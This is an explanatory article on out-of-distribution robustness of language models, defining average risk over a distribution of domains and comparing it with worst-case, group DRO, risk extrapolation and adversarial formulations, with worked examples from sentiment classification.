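# Out-of-distribution robustness of language models as average risk over distribution shifts

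## Risk, domains and distribution shift

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs on data that differ from its training data. It matters in practice for language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to process or produce text, because people type things into them that nobody had in mind when collecting the training text. On one common definition, a model is robust if its expected error is low on average over the many kinds of data it might receive. This definition builds on a few older terms from statistical learning theory, which one example can introduce.

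A company that wants to label short texts as positive, neutral or negative might train a classifier on product reviews, which come with star ratings, and then use it on tweets. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* with T5, a language model from Google. They trained it on 30,000 Amazon reviews, 10,000 each with one star (negative), three stars (neutral) and five stars (positive). The model correctly labeled 90.94% of held-out Amazon reviews but only 49.90% of tweets. The tweets were evenly divided among the three labels, so random guessing would have scored about 33%.

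### Loss, risk and domain

Here f is the model, x is an input text, and y is the correct output, usually called the label in classification. The loss, ℓ(f(x), y), measures how wrong one output is. For a classifier, it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Tasks such as summarizing have no single right output, which makes the loss hard to choose. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) calls robustness "less well defined" for generated text because the field lacks reliable measures of the quality of such text.

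A domain, written e, is one distribution of inputs and correct outputs, such as Amazon reviews with their ratings. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, split it into two parts, a distribution that says how likely each input is and a rule that gives each input its label. They let the rule return a fraction, which covers texts whose label is partly a matter of chance. Some of the theory calls a domain an environment. The risk of a model in a domain is its expected loss there:

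R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from domain e.

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the probability of a wrong answer, or one minus accuracy. The T5 classifier therefore has an estimated risk of about 9% on reviews and about 50% on tweets.

This definition does not specify how large a domain is. Yuan and colleagues merged 29 product categories into a single domain, "Amazon". In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) divided the same kind of data much more finely, treating women's clothing, men's clothing and shoes as separate domains. They also divided restaurant reviews into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food, and paired short film reviews by experts with long ones by ordinary viewers. All of these are legitimate domains, so anyone who wants to average over domains must first choose how to divide the data.

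### What a held-out score can and cannot show

Nobody can compute a risk exactly, because nobody has the full distribution. A developer can estimate it by keeping some labelled examples out of training and taking the average loss on them. This works well if the test examples and the examples the model will later receive come from the training distribution, as most of machine learning assumes. Such data are called in-distribution. Under this assumption, even a modest test set gives a good estimate. If a classifier's true error on reviews is 9%, its error on 1,000 held-out reviews will be within about 1.8 percentage points of that roughly 19 times in 20.

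The held-out score is still an accurate measure of performance on reviews, but tweets are out-of-distribution. Two classifiers could agree on every Amazon review ever written, and so have identical held-out scores, yet disagree on every tweet. One might label every tweet correctly and the other every tweet wrongly, and no number of further reviews would show a developer which is which. A bigger test set of reviews would only narrow the error bars on performance on reviews, when the developer now needs to know performance on tweets.

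Ben-David and colleagues worked out what one would have to add to the old score to get a guarantee about the new domain. For a classifier with two possible answers, a source domain S (the reviews) and a target domain T (the tweets), their simplest result is

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + d₁(S, T) + (how far the two labelling rules differ).

The middle term, d₁, is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any one set of inputs. It ranges from 0, for identical input distributions, to 2, for distributions with no inputs in common. Reviews and tweets have almost no texts in common, so d₁ is close to 2. The bound is therefore greater than 1, which makes it uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1.

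Ben-David and colleagues point out that the measure is stricter than it needs to be and that a finite sample does not give an accurate estimate of it. Their replacement counts only differences between domains that could affect the type of classifier in use. A developer can estimate it from unlabelled text, roughly by training a second classifier to tell reviews from tweets. The worse that classifier does, the closer the domains are. The refined bound still includes the combined error of the best single classifier on both domains. Estimating that error takes labelled tweets, and without them the developer has to assume it is small. If no classifier of the chosen type does well on both reviews and tweets, a low error on reviews is no reason to expect a low error on tweets.

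### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is the difference between the training distribution and the one on which people test or use the model. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sort shifts by which part of the distribution moves. The joint distribution of texts and labels factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y),

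where P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the text and P(x | y) the probability of a text given its label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. "I love this blender" is positive on both Amazon and Twitter, but sentences like it are rarer on Twitter, where hashtags, abbreviations and jokes take their place. A model can still do worse after such a shift, because it learned the rule only from the texts in its training set. If "sent it back" goes with one star in thousands of reviews, the model learns a pattern that is true of reviews but almost useless on tweets.

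Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, P(y), while the distribution of texts for each answer stays the same. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on data that was half spam but used where only 10% of messages are spam. Suppose the filter misses 2% of spam and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate mail. Its risk is 6% on the training mixture and 9.2% on the new one, even though its error rate on each type of message is unchanged. Label shift is the most tractable of the shifts because anyone who knows the new frequencies can calculate the new risk by reweighting the old error rates.

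Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input can have a different correct answer in the new domain. For example, a review that reads only "Completely unpredictable" is praise if it is about a thriller but a serious complaint if it is about a car's brakes. A classifier that receives only the text must give the same answer for both, so one trained on film reviews will get the car review wrong. More training data from film reviews would make it more confident in the wrong answer.

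Terminology varies across the literature. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one published definition of covariate shift in which P(y | x) changes, although the term usually means that it stays fixed, and they call label shift "prior probability shift". They also restrict covariate shift to cases where the input determines the label, and label shift to cases where the label determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms. Language tasks fit this scheme awkwardly because the causal direction varies between them. A reviewer's opinion shapes the review, but someone labeling a stranger's tweet infers the label from the text.

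Label shift cannot explain the fall in accuracy from 91% to 50%, because Yuan and colleagues balanced the three answers in both the training reviews and the tweets. Covariate shift is surely present, and concept shift probably is too, since "neutral" may mean different things in the two places. A three-star review tends to mix praise and complaint, whereas a neutral tweet may express no opinion at all. The accuracy figures don't show how much each shift contributed. Unlabelled tweets would not show this either, however many there were, because many different joint distributions of texts and labels fit the same observed texts, as Tasche (2023) explains for the related task of estimating label frequencies. An answer therefore requires an assumption about the shift, usually that it is either pure covariate shift or pure label shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both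 factors change at once as rare and, for the time being, "impossible to solve". For language, the claim that such cases are impossible to solve looks safer than the claim that they are rare.

### Generalization, adaptation and detection

The same shift can pose different problems, depending on what developers are allowed to know about the new domain. In domain generalization, they have no data from that domain (here, tweets), labelled or unlabelled, during training. The T5 experiment used this setting. Wang and colleagues describe the robustness that NLP researchers usually have in mind as "generalization without adaptation", and the average over domains belongs to this setting.

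Domain adaptation allows some data from the new domain. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use the term only when that data is unlabelled, and call it transfer learning when labels are available. Ben-David and colleagues also include cases with a few labelled examples, as when a new user of a spam filter has begun marking messages by hand. They train the model to minimise α times the error on the new data plus (1 − α) times the error on the old, and show that the best α depends on how far apart the domains are and how much data comes from each. A good result after adaptation reflects the method and the extra data together, so it is weak evidence about how the model would have done without them.

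Out-of-distribution detection has a different aim, which is to recognise unfamiliar input, usually so that the system can decline to answer or pass the text to a person. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, describe the standard method, which flags an input when the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer falls below a threshold. Researchers then score the detector by how many unfamiliar texts it catches against how many familiar ones it flags by mistake. A detector that flagged every tweet and no familiar text would get a perfect score, even if the classifier behind it labelled no tweets. The method also depends on the model's confidence being meaningful, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that confidence estimates themselves get worse under distribution shift. Tamang and colleagues want models that can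 both generalize and reject unfamiliar input, which seems right for a deployed product, but the two abilities need separate measurements.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Most of this theory dates from a time when a model had one training set. Language models are now trained in at least two stages. Pretraining trains the model to predict hidden or next words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then updates the model's parameters again using a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as the 30,000 labelled reviews.

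A user can also apply a model without changing its parameters. In zero-shot use, the model receives only an instruction ("Is this text positive, neutral or negative?") and the text. In-context learning adds a few worked examples to the prompt. Yuan and colleagues tested these methods on the same reviews and tweets, using a T5 model with three billion parameters (T5-3B) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

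| Model and way of using it | Accuracy on reviews (%) | Accuracy on tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, zero-shot | 84.55 | 34.27 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned on reviews | 90.63 | 50.93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | 85.63 | 68.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reviews as examples in the prompt | 87.75 | 65.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, tweets as examples in the prompt | not tested | 66.79 |

The two T5-3B rows show that fine-tuning on reviews raised the model's score on tweets by almost 17 points, from a zero-shot score barely above guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on tweets because it was a different and more capable model. Putting tweets into its prompt, a limited form of domain adaptation, left it slightly below its own zero-shot score. The models are three years old and their scores are of little interest now, but the pattern of the fine-tuned model leading on reviews and the general model leading by far on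 tweets held for most of the dataset pairs that Yuan and colleagues tried.

In comparing the models, they caution that it is hard to identify any "training distribution" for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was pretrained on an enormous amount of public text, possibly including these tweets. The term is fairly clear for T5 fine-tuned on reviews, at least if one ignores pretraining.

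## The definition: expected risk over a distribution of domains

The T5 classifier had a much higher risk on tweets than on Amazon reviews, and each additional domain would add another risk value. Measuring robustness with a single number requires a rule for combining these values. The average-risk definition multiplies the risk in each domain by the probability of encountering that domain, then adds up the results.

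### The formula

In symbols, the average risk of a model f is

R_Q(f) = E_{e ~ Q} E_{(x, y) ~ P_e} [ℓ(f(x), y)].

The inner expectation averages the loss over P_e, the distribution of texts and correct outputs in domain e, which gives the risk R_e(f) from the previous section. The outer expectation averages R_e(f) over Q, a probability distribution over domains, so likely domains carry more weight than unlikely ones. For a finite list of domains, the outer expectation is the sum of Q(e) × R_e(f) over the list.

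The two expectations correspond to two levels of sampling. We first draw a domain from Q, say tweets, and then draw a text and its label from that domain's distribution, P_e. With the 0-or-1 loss, R_Q(f) is the probability that the model gets that text wrong. A developer who collects a thousand tweets has sampled a thousand times from P_e but only once from Q.

A model counts as robust if its average risk is low. The definition sets no threshold for "low", so in practice people use it to rank models, and a ranking is only meaningful if all the models are evaluated with the same Q and loss.

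An invented example shows the arithmetic. Two sentiment classifiers, A and B, meet four domains:

| Domain | Weight in Q | Error of A (%) | Error of B (%) | Weight × error, A | Weight × error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 0.4 | 5 | 14 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Film reviews | 0.3 | 10 | 15 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Tweets | 0.2 | 20 | 18 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Dialect posts | 0.1 | 45 | 25 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
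| Average risk | | | | 13.5 | 16.2 |

By this definition A is the more robust model, even though it mislabels nearly half of all dialect posts. Those posts make up a tenth of Q and contribute a third of A's average risk, but A's lower error on the two kinds of review more than makes up for this. Equal weights would reverse the ranking, with average risks of 20% for A and 18% for B. If the other three domains keep their relative proportions, B has the lower average risk once dialect posts make up more than about 21% of the total.

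Suppose also that both classifiers learned from product reviews. "Out-of-distribution" suggests leaving that domain out of the average. If we drop it and scale the other weights up to sum to 1, A's average risk is 19.2% and B's is 17.7%, so B now has the lower risk. Theorists usually keep the training domains in the average. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022), for instance, defines Q over all possible domains, including those used for training. A low average risk may therefore partly reflect ordinary in-distribution accuracy.

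### From blood samples to language models

The definition began with a medical problem. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) wanted to automate a step in diagnosing blood diseases. A machine measures thousands of cells from a patient's blood, and an expert marks which are of the relevant type, such as lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell. The measurements vary between patients for biological and technical reasons, so each patient is a domain. A laboratory has labelled samples from past patients and wants a program that works on the next patient, whose cells are unlabelled.

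Blanchard, Lee and Scott assumed that the distributions for individual patients are independent draws from one distribution over distributions, μ, which plays the role of Q. They justified this by arguing that almost every cell type tends to score high or low on the same measurements in all patients, so past patients are informative about new ones. In the journal version, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) credit the idea of sampling at two levels to Baxter (2000), who studied programs that learn how to learn and proposed a distribution over learning tasks. Baxter called that distribution, rather than a single domain, an "environment".

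In the original formula, from Blanchard and colleagues, f takes two inputs, the single cell x and the distribution P_X of all the cells in the same sample. The expert similarly looks at a scatter plot of the whole sample before drawing a line around the lymphocytes. For text, the equivalent would be reading through many unlabelled tweets before labelling any one of them. According to Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, most later research dropped the second input, largely because the field adopted image data sets on which a single classifier can do well in every domain.

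Replacing f(P_X, x) with f(x) gives the formula above. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applied this formula to large language models, calling it "one popular formulation" of out-of-distribution robustness. The paper presents it alongside the usual formula for adversarial robustness, which takes the highest loss that a small, deliberate change to an input can cause. The out-of-distribution formulation is popular at least among theorists. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) calls average risk the "conceptually simplest" goal of domain generalization and the one that learning theory has analysed most often.

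Wang, Hu and colleagues write the formula as a training objective, to be minimised over f. They then test models that are already trained, so only the average risk matters, on one data set of product reviews and one of medical diagnoses. Two data sets are a very small sample of all possible distributions, so the formula is better read as background to their tests than as what they measured.

### Why the number of domains matters

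Nobody can observe Q directly. A developer has N training domains with, say, n labelled examples in each, and can compute an average training error by taking the mean loss within each domain and then averaging the N results. Blanchard and colleagues asked how far this average can be from the true average risk.

Their 2011 theorem covers kernel methods, a family of classifiers that compare each new input with the training examples. It holds for all the classifiers in a class of limited complexity at once, which is necessary because training picks one of them after looking at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every one of them is at most

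C₁ ((log N + log(1/δ)) / n)^(α/2) + C₂ / √N + C₃ √(log(1/δ) / N).

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the loss and on the class of classifiers, and α is a smoothness exponent between 0 and 1. The first term arises because f uses the domain's input distribution, which it has to estimate from n examples, so this term shrinks as n grows. The other two terms depend on the number of domains N but not on n. If N stays fixed, more data from those domains can't bring the bound below these terms.

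This is not a quirk of kernel methods, and a simpler calculation shows where it comes from. Take one fixed model and estimate its average risk from N domains drawn independently from Q, with n test examples in each. The variance of the estimate is

V_between / N + V_within / (N n),

where V_between is the variance of R_e(f) from one domain to another and V_within is the average variance of the loss inside a domain. Examples from the same domain share whatever is peculiar to it, so more of them reduce only the second term.

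Suppose Q covers thousands of websites, and model A has an error rate of 5% on 40% of the sites, 10% on 30%, 20% on 20% and 45% on the remaining 10%. Its average risk is still 13.5%. A tester who can label only 1,000 texts has to decide how to divide them among the sites.

| Websites sampled | Texts from each | Standard deviation of the estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 11.9 |
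| 10 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 |

The labelling costs the same in every row, but the first estimate is nearly useless. Even a million texts from the single website would only reduce its standard deviation to 11.8 points.

The 2021 version of the theorem shows the dependence on N even more clearly. Blanchard and colleagues treat each labelled data set as a single sample and allow any dependence among the examples inside it. Their bound is a constant divided by √N. It does not involve n because it applies to the expected loss on new data sets whose examples and sizes are generated in the same way as those of the training sets.

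Blanchard and colleagues also prove that their method is consistent. As the number of domains and the number of examples per domain grow, its average risk approaches the lowest value that any f(P_X, x) could reach, whatever Q is. This guarantee seems surprisingly broad compared with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which is only useful if the two domains are close and some classifier does well on both. One reason is that Blanchard and colleagues have an easier target, the best average over domains, which may still be poor. Domain adaptation aims for the best possible performance on one particular domain.

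The other reason is the assumption that the training domains and the future domain are independent draws from the same Q. This is the usual assumption of in-distribution data, applied to domains instead of texts. It is weaker because any two domains may differ in their inputs, their labelling rules or both, but it can still fail. If a company trains on fifty review sites and then receives dialect posts, the theorem guarantees nothing about performance on those posts. Either Q contains only review sites, and the average risk does not include dialect posts, or Q also contains dialect posts, and the fifty review sites were not a random sample from it.

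Li and colleagues extended the analysis to models that see only x and to a much wider range of models, including neural networks. They assume a loss between 0 and 1 that changes gradually with the model's output. Their bound adds several terms to the average training error, including 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2N). With δ = 0.05 and ten training domains, this term alone is about 1.29, although the loss can never exceed 1. Getting it below 0.1 would take roughly 1,660 domains, and the bound would still include the terms for model complexity. Few language data sets have that many domains, so the bound is of little use for certifying a model, but it does show what the error depends on.

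*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) defines the "domain sample complexity" of a learning problem as the smallest number of training domains that lets some algorithm meet a chosen performance standard, with a chosen probability, for every distribution over the family of domains.

### When pooling the domains is sound

The obvious way to train on several domains is to put all the examples into one pile and minimise the average error on the pile. This ignores the domains altogether, yet the definition gives it a good justification. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the model sees only x, its average risk is exactly its ordinary risk in a single "average" domain,

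P_Q(x, y) = Σ_e Q(e) P_e(x, y),

because an expectation of expectations is just one expectation over the mixture. A developer who could sample from this mixture would be back in the standard setting of machine learning, and could use all of its methods.

Whether a real dataset resembles the mixture depends first on how the developer chose the domains. They need to be a large random sample from Q, for the reasons above. A developer who picked a few domains by hand has to weight them explicitly.

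*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that plain pooling weights each domain by its number of examples, which may reflect only how easy the data were to collect. If the pooled data contained 97,000 product reviews and 1,000 texts from each of the other three domains, model A would have an error of 5.6%, although its true average risk is 13.5%. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this by averaging within each domain first, so that all the sampled domains count equally. This is correct when the domains are drawn at random from Q, because more probable kinds of domain then appear more often in the sample. The two methods give the same result when all the domains have the same number of examples.

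Training error also underestimates the average risk. Li and colleagues show that error on held-out examples from the training domains is still an optimistic estimate, since the model has already adjusted to those domains, but that holding out entire domains gives an unbiased one. They also find that models should be simpler or more strongly regularised to do well on new domains, because a model can overfit to its sample of domains as well as to its sample of texts.

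Even when the pooled error is a good estimate, minimising it may not give a very good model. The review "Completely unpredictable" is positive about a thriller but negative about a car's brakes. Suppose that 60% of the reviews with this text are about films and 40% are about cars. A classifier that uses only the text does best by always predicting "positive", which is wrong for 40% of them. A classifier that was also given the domain could get them all right.

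Zhu and colleagues use the term posterior drift for concept shift that changes the best answer from one domain to another. They prove upper and lower bounds on how much knowing something about the domain lowers the best achievable risk. The upper bound is the probability that the best pooled classifier and the best domain-informed classifier disagree. The lower bound weights each disagreement by how clear-cut the right answer is once the domain is known. In the example, both bounds are 40%. If a single classifier is best in every domain, both bounds are zero, and pooling the domains does not raise the best achievable risk.

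This would explain why elaborate methods for domain generalization rarely beat well-tuned pooling. Zhu and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks consist of images for which one classifier is best in every domain, since a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a painting. They expect language to be different, because people disagree about whether a given sentence is offensive or positive. In one of their set-ups, each annotator is a domain, and the classifier also receives facts such as the annotator's age.

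Pooling can be very hard to beat, as the original application shows. Blanchard and colleagues trained on ten patients and tested on 25 others. Pooling mislabelled 2.32% of the cells, compared with 2.29% for their own method, which also used each patient's input distribution. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) nonetheless takes their theory to indicate that keeping the domains apart is better than mixing them into one data set. Treating the mixture as a single domain does loosen the theorem's upper bound on the error, but that does not prove that pooling leads to a higher error.

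Users of language models can also get around the problem by stating the domain in the prompt, for example "this is a review of car brakes", which makes the domain part of x. The same f can then give different answers for the thriller review and the brake review, and average risk over such prompts includes the benefit.

### Other definitions in recent surveys

Researchers who work on language models often use "robustness" to mean something other than expected risk over a distribution of domains. Kumar and Mishra (2025) complain in *Robustness in Large Language Models* that studies are hard to compare because there is no standard definition. Their survey and another from 2025 both support this.

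Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness as maintaining performance, consistency and reliability across a wide range of prompts. Their formula combines the loss on the original data, the loss on altered data and a measure of the difference between the two. It takes the maximum over all permitted alterations, so a model is judged by its result under the most harmful one. The formula doesn't weight alterations by probability, so a rare one counts as much as a common one. If the permitted alterations were the four domains of the example, the comparison would depend largely on dialect posts, and B would win.

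For out-of-distribution data, Zhang and colleagues add two conditions. One is that the distance between the new distribution and the original may not exceed a limit η, so the definition does not cover data further away. Average risk has no such limit and weights even a very strange domain by its probability. The limit is hard to apply to text. By the measure d₁ from the previous section, most pairs of text domains are almost as far apart as reviews and tweets, so any η would include nearly all of them or nearly none.

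The survey's second condition is that the model must give either the correct output or the answer "not known". Unlike the usual form of average risk, this condition distinguishes refusals from wrong answers. Suppose that model A declined to label any dialect posts. Under the 0-or-1 loss each refusal is an error, so A's average risk rises from 13.5% to 19%, although many users would prefer no label to one that is wrong 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues would count A's behaviour on those posts as robust, but a model that answered "not known" to everything would also meet their condition perfectly. A different loss solves both problems. If a refusal has a loss of 0.3, the cautious version of A has an average risk of 12%, and a model that always refuses has one of 30%. The definition of average risk allows any loss, so the objection applies only to scoring answers as simply right or wrong.

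Kumar and Mishra's working definition of robustness is broader. It is the ability to maintain consistent performance, reliability and intended behaviour when inputs, contexts or data distributions vary, and it explicitly covers safety and fairness. A model that resists attempts to talk it out of its safety rules is more robust in this sense, but that resistance lowers its average risk only if Q includes such attempts and the loss penalises giving in to them.

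For out-of-distribution generalization they ask that a model "maintain performance" on data from a distribution other than the training one. They don't specify a set of domains or whether to take an average or a maximum over them, so it is unclear how to score a model that does well in some domains and fails in others. "Maintain" also implies a comparison with performance on the training distribution. If both classifiers learned from product reviews, A's error rises from 5% there to an average of 19.2% on the other three domains, while B's rises from 14% to 17.7%, so B maintains its performance far better. A classifier that is wrong half the time in every domain also maintains its performance, even though its average risk of 50% is too high for it to be useful.

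## Average, worst case or quantile

In the invented example, classifier A has a lower average risk than classifier B (13.5% against 16.2%), but A mislabels 45% of dialect posts and B only 25%. Someone who still considers B more robust must object to combining the four risks by averaging. Theorists have proposed several alternatives, each answering a particular objection to the average.

### The case for the average

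A general-purpose model is used in many domains, so an operator who has to choose one model for everybody needs a figure that covers them all. The average risk does this, but it can be low even when the model fails in one domain. A's low error on product reviews does not help a person who writes only in dialect. The simplest remedy is to publish the risk in each domain next to the average. The average also limits how common high-risk domains can be. By Markov's inequality, the domains with a risk of at least t have a combined probability of at most R_Q(f)/t, so an average of 13.5% guarantees that domains with an error rate of 45% or more make up at most 30% of Q.

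The average also takes into account how often each domain occurs. A given error rate causes four times as many errors in a domain that supplies 40% of the inputs as in one that supplies 10%. But these frequencies may be unknown. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the assumption of a distribution over domains "pointless" when there are only three or four training domains, because so few can hardly represent it. That is a good reason not to estimate Q from the training domains, but a developer may have other information about Q, and a rough estimate can be enough. In the example, the developer only needs to know whether dialect posts make up more or less than about 21% of the inputs, the share at which the ranking changes. If the comparison ignores frequencies, one very unlikely domain can decide it.

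Finally, averaging assumes that losses add up, so that enough small gains in one place make up for a large loss in another. This is reasonable for mislabelled film reviews, but much less so for a model that gives dangerous medical advice to people who write in a particular dialect, since correctly labelled film reviews don't help them. One reply is to choose a loss that gives harmful errors more weight. If an error on a dialect post counted three times as much as any other, the average loss would be 0.225 for A and 0.212 for B, so B would rank above A. (The ranking changes at a factor of 2.35.) Such weighting works for harms that are serious but comparable with others. Anyone who thinks that no number of small gains could justify the harm needs a separate ceiling on the risk in that domain, because no finite weight expresses that view.

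### Worst-case risk

The most cautious alternative judges a model by the domain in which it does worst:

R_max(f) = max R_e(f), over all domains e in a set E.

This formula doesn't contain Q, so it can be used without knowing the frequencies. In the example, B has the lower worst-case risk, at 25% against 45%. However, a model with an error rate of 25% in every domain would tie with B, even though B is better in three domains and equal in the fourth.

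The result depends heavily on E. As Eastwood and colleagues note, minimising worst-case risk is impossible without restrictions on how the domains may differ. For any classifier, there is a conceivable domain in which all its answers are wrong. If E contains all conceivable domains, every classifier has a worst-case risk of 100%, so worst-case risk can't be used to distinguish good classifiers from bad ones.

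Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, is the general name for training against the worst distribution in a chosen set. Some versions allow every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. Group DRO, the version that fits this discussion best, allows every mixture of the training domains and solves

min over f of max over q of Σ_e q_e R_e(f),

where the weights q_e are non-negative and sum to 1. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the maximum always equals the risk in the single worst domain. In practice the training algorithm keeps raising the weight of whichever domains currently have a high loss. The method described in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also allows for uncertainty about the distribution inside each group.

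Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of known domains, but an experiment by Eastwood and colleagues shows that it may do little beyond that. Models had to classify colored images of handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9), with noisy labels that the digit's shape predicts correctly only 75% of the time. Red digits belong to the low class 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Color helps predict the class in every mixture of the training domains, so a model trained with group DRO can still rely on it. Group DRO's accuracy on the test domain was 29.0%, barely above the 27.9% from pooling the training data and well below the 50% expected from guessing.

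*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes a larger set, on the assumption that future shifts will resemble those between the training domains but may be more extreme. It lets some of the weights q_e be negative, down to a limit λ. With m domains, the quantity to minimise becomes

(1 − mλ) max_e R_e(f) + λ Σ_e R_e(f).

At λ = 0 the formula is group DRO. At λ = −0.1 it gives 55% for classifier A and 27.8% for B, so it penalises A heavily for its uneven performance. As λ becomes more negative, the formula forces the risks to be equal. A simpler version adds the variance of the training risks to the loss as a penalty. On the coloured digits it reached 71.6% accuracy, close to the 72.1% of a model given no colour information, but only 55.2% without a warm-up of ordinary pooled training.

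Equal risks are desirable only if the domains are equally hard. According to the same paper, the penalty can make a model predict equally badly everywhere when some domains contain more noise than others. Sentiment labels probably have this problem, since people disagree more about some kinds of text than others.

Another way to limit E is to list the changes that might happen to an input. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, start from one training distribution and a collection of transformations, each of which changes the inputs but leaves the correct labels alone. The learner picks the classifier whose training error under the worst transformation is lowest. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true worst-case risk is within ε of the best achievable, provided that the number of training examples is of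 the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, of the classifiers combined with the transformations. It can be far larger than the VC dimension of the classifiers alone, but it is no larger for linear transformations and many neural networks. If some classifier in the class makes no errors under any of the transformations, the learner can skip the worst-case calculation and run ordinary training on all the transformed copies. The guarantee covers only the transformations on the list and assumes there is no concept shift.

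### One change for all inputs, or one for each

Worst-case risk over domains is easy to confuse with adversarial robustness, which also involves a maximum. For a set of transformations T, Montasser and colleagues write the two as

max over T of E[ℓ(f(T(x)), y)]  and  E[max over T of ℓ(f(T(x)), y)].

In worst-case risk, the adversary must apply the same transformation to every input. In adversarial risk, the adversary sees each input first and can choose a different transformation for each, so adversarial risk is never smaller than worst-case risk.

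Suppose that lowercasing texts makes a classifier fail on 10% of them, and that removing punctuation makes it fail on a different 20%. The worst-case risk over the two shifts is 20%, the failure rate when punctuation is removed. The adversarial risk is 30%, because the adversary can choose whichever change makes the classifier fail on each text. If both shifts are equally likely, the average risk is 15%.

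The gap can be much larger than this. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that withstand a lot of random noise but fail after tiny changes designed for the particular image and classifier. Such changes exist for virtually any image. A low average risk over random disturbances is therefore very weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

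For language models, the distinction depends on whether the attacker sees each request before composing the attack. A fixed string added to every request belongs on the left, as Montasser and colleagues point out, because the attacker composes it before seeing the requests. Rewording each request separately until the attack succeeds belongs on the right.

Methods developed for one problem can still be applied to the other. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) treated each method of attacking an image classifier as a domain and added the variance penalty from risk extrapolation. They scored the classifiers adversarially, counting an image as correct only if the classifier withstood every attack in the set. Accuracy rose from the previous best of 3.4% to 25.9% on handwritten digits, and from 16.9% to 23.5% on small color photographs.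 The method often lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

### The proof against average-case training

Eastwood and colleagues give a stronger reason to reject the average. They write that predictors that perform well on average "provably lack robustness", in that they can perform quite poorly on large subsets of the possible domains. For the proof they cite Nagarajan and colleagues, whose theorems are narrower than this claim. The theorems concern the worst-case performance of linear classifiers trained on pooled data by gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of reducing training error.

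The standard illustration is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, but the test photographs reverse this. It would be no surprise if a classifier used the background when the animals were hard to recognise, so Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. They required that:

- the animal's shape always determines the right answer;
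- the distribution of shapes is the same in every domain;
- among animals of one kind, the background is unrelated to the individual's shape;
- the background takes only two values in training;
- shape and background reach the classifier as separate inputs.

Even so, the classifier uses the background. Gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that gets every training example right by a fixed margin. One way to achieve this is to use shape for all the examples. Another is to let the background deal with the majority and use shape for the few exceptions, such as cows on sand. Nagarajan and colleagues observed in image data that fitting more examples takes larger weights, so the second way is cheaper. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. Their theorem states that the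 weight w on the background satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8. When w is close to 1, moving a cow from grass to sand shifts its score by about 2. The classifier was right on grass by a margin of only about 1, so it is wrong on sand. If r is close to 1, w has to be close to 0.

A second theorem covers data without this geometric problem. The classifier picks up the background early in training, and the background's influence then fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. It fades more slowly when the correlation in the training data is stronger. To check this on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated the majority images until they outnumbered the exceptions by ten to one. The networks became more dependent on the misleading feature, even though duplicates do not change the geometry. The theory also shows that linear classifiers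 do not fail on these easy tasks when neither problem is present.

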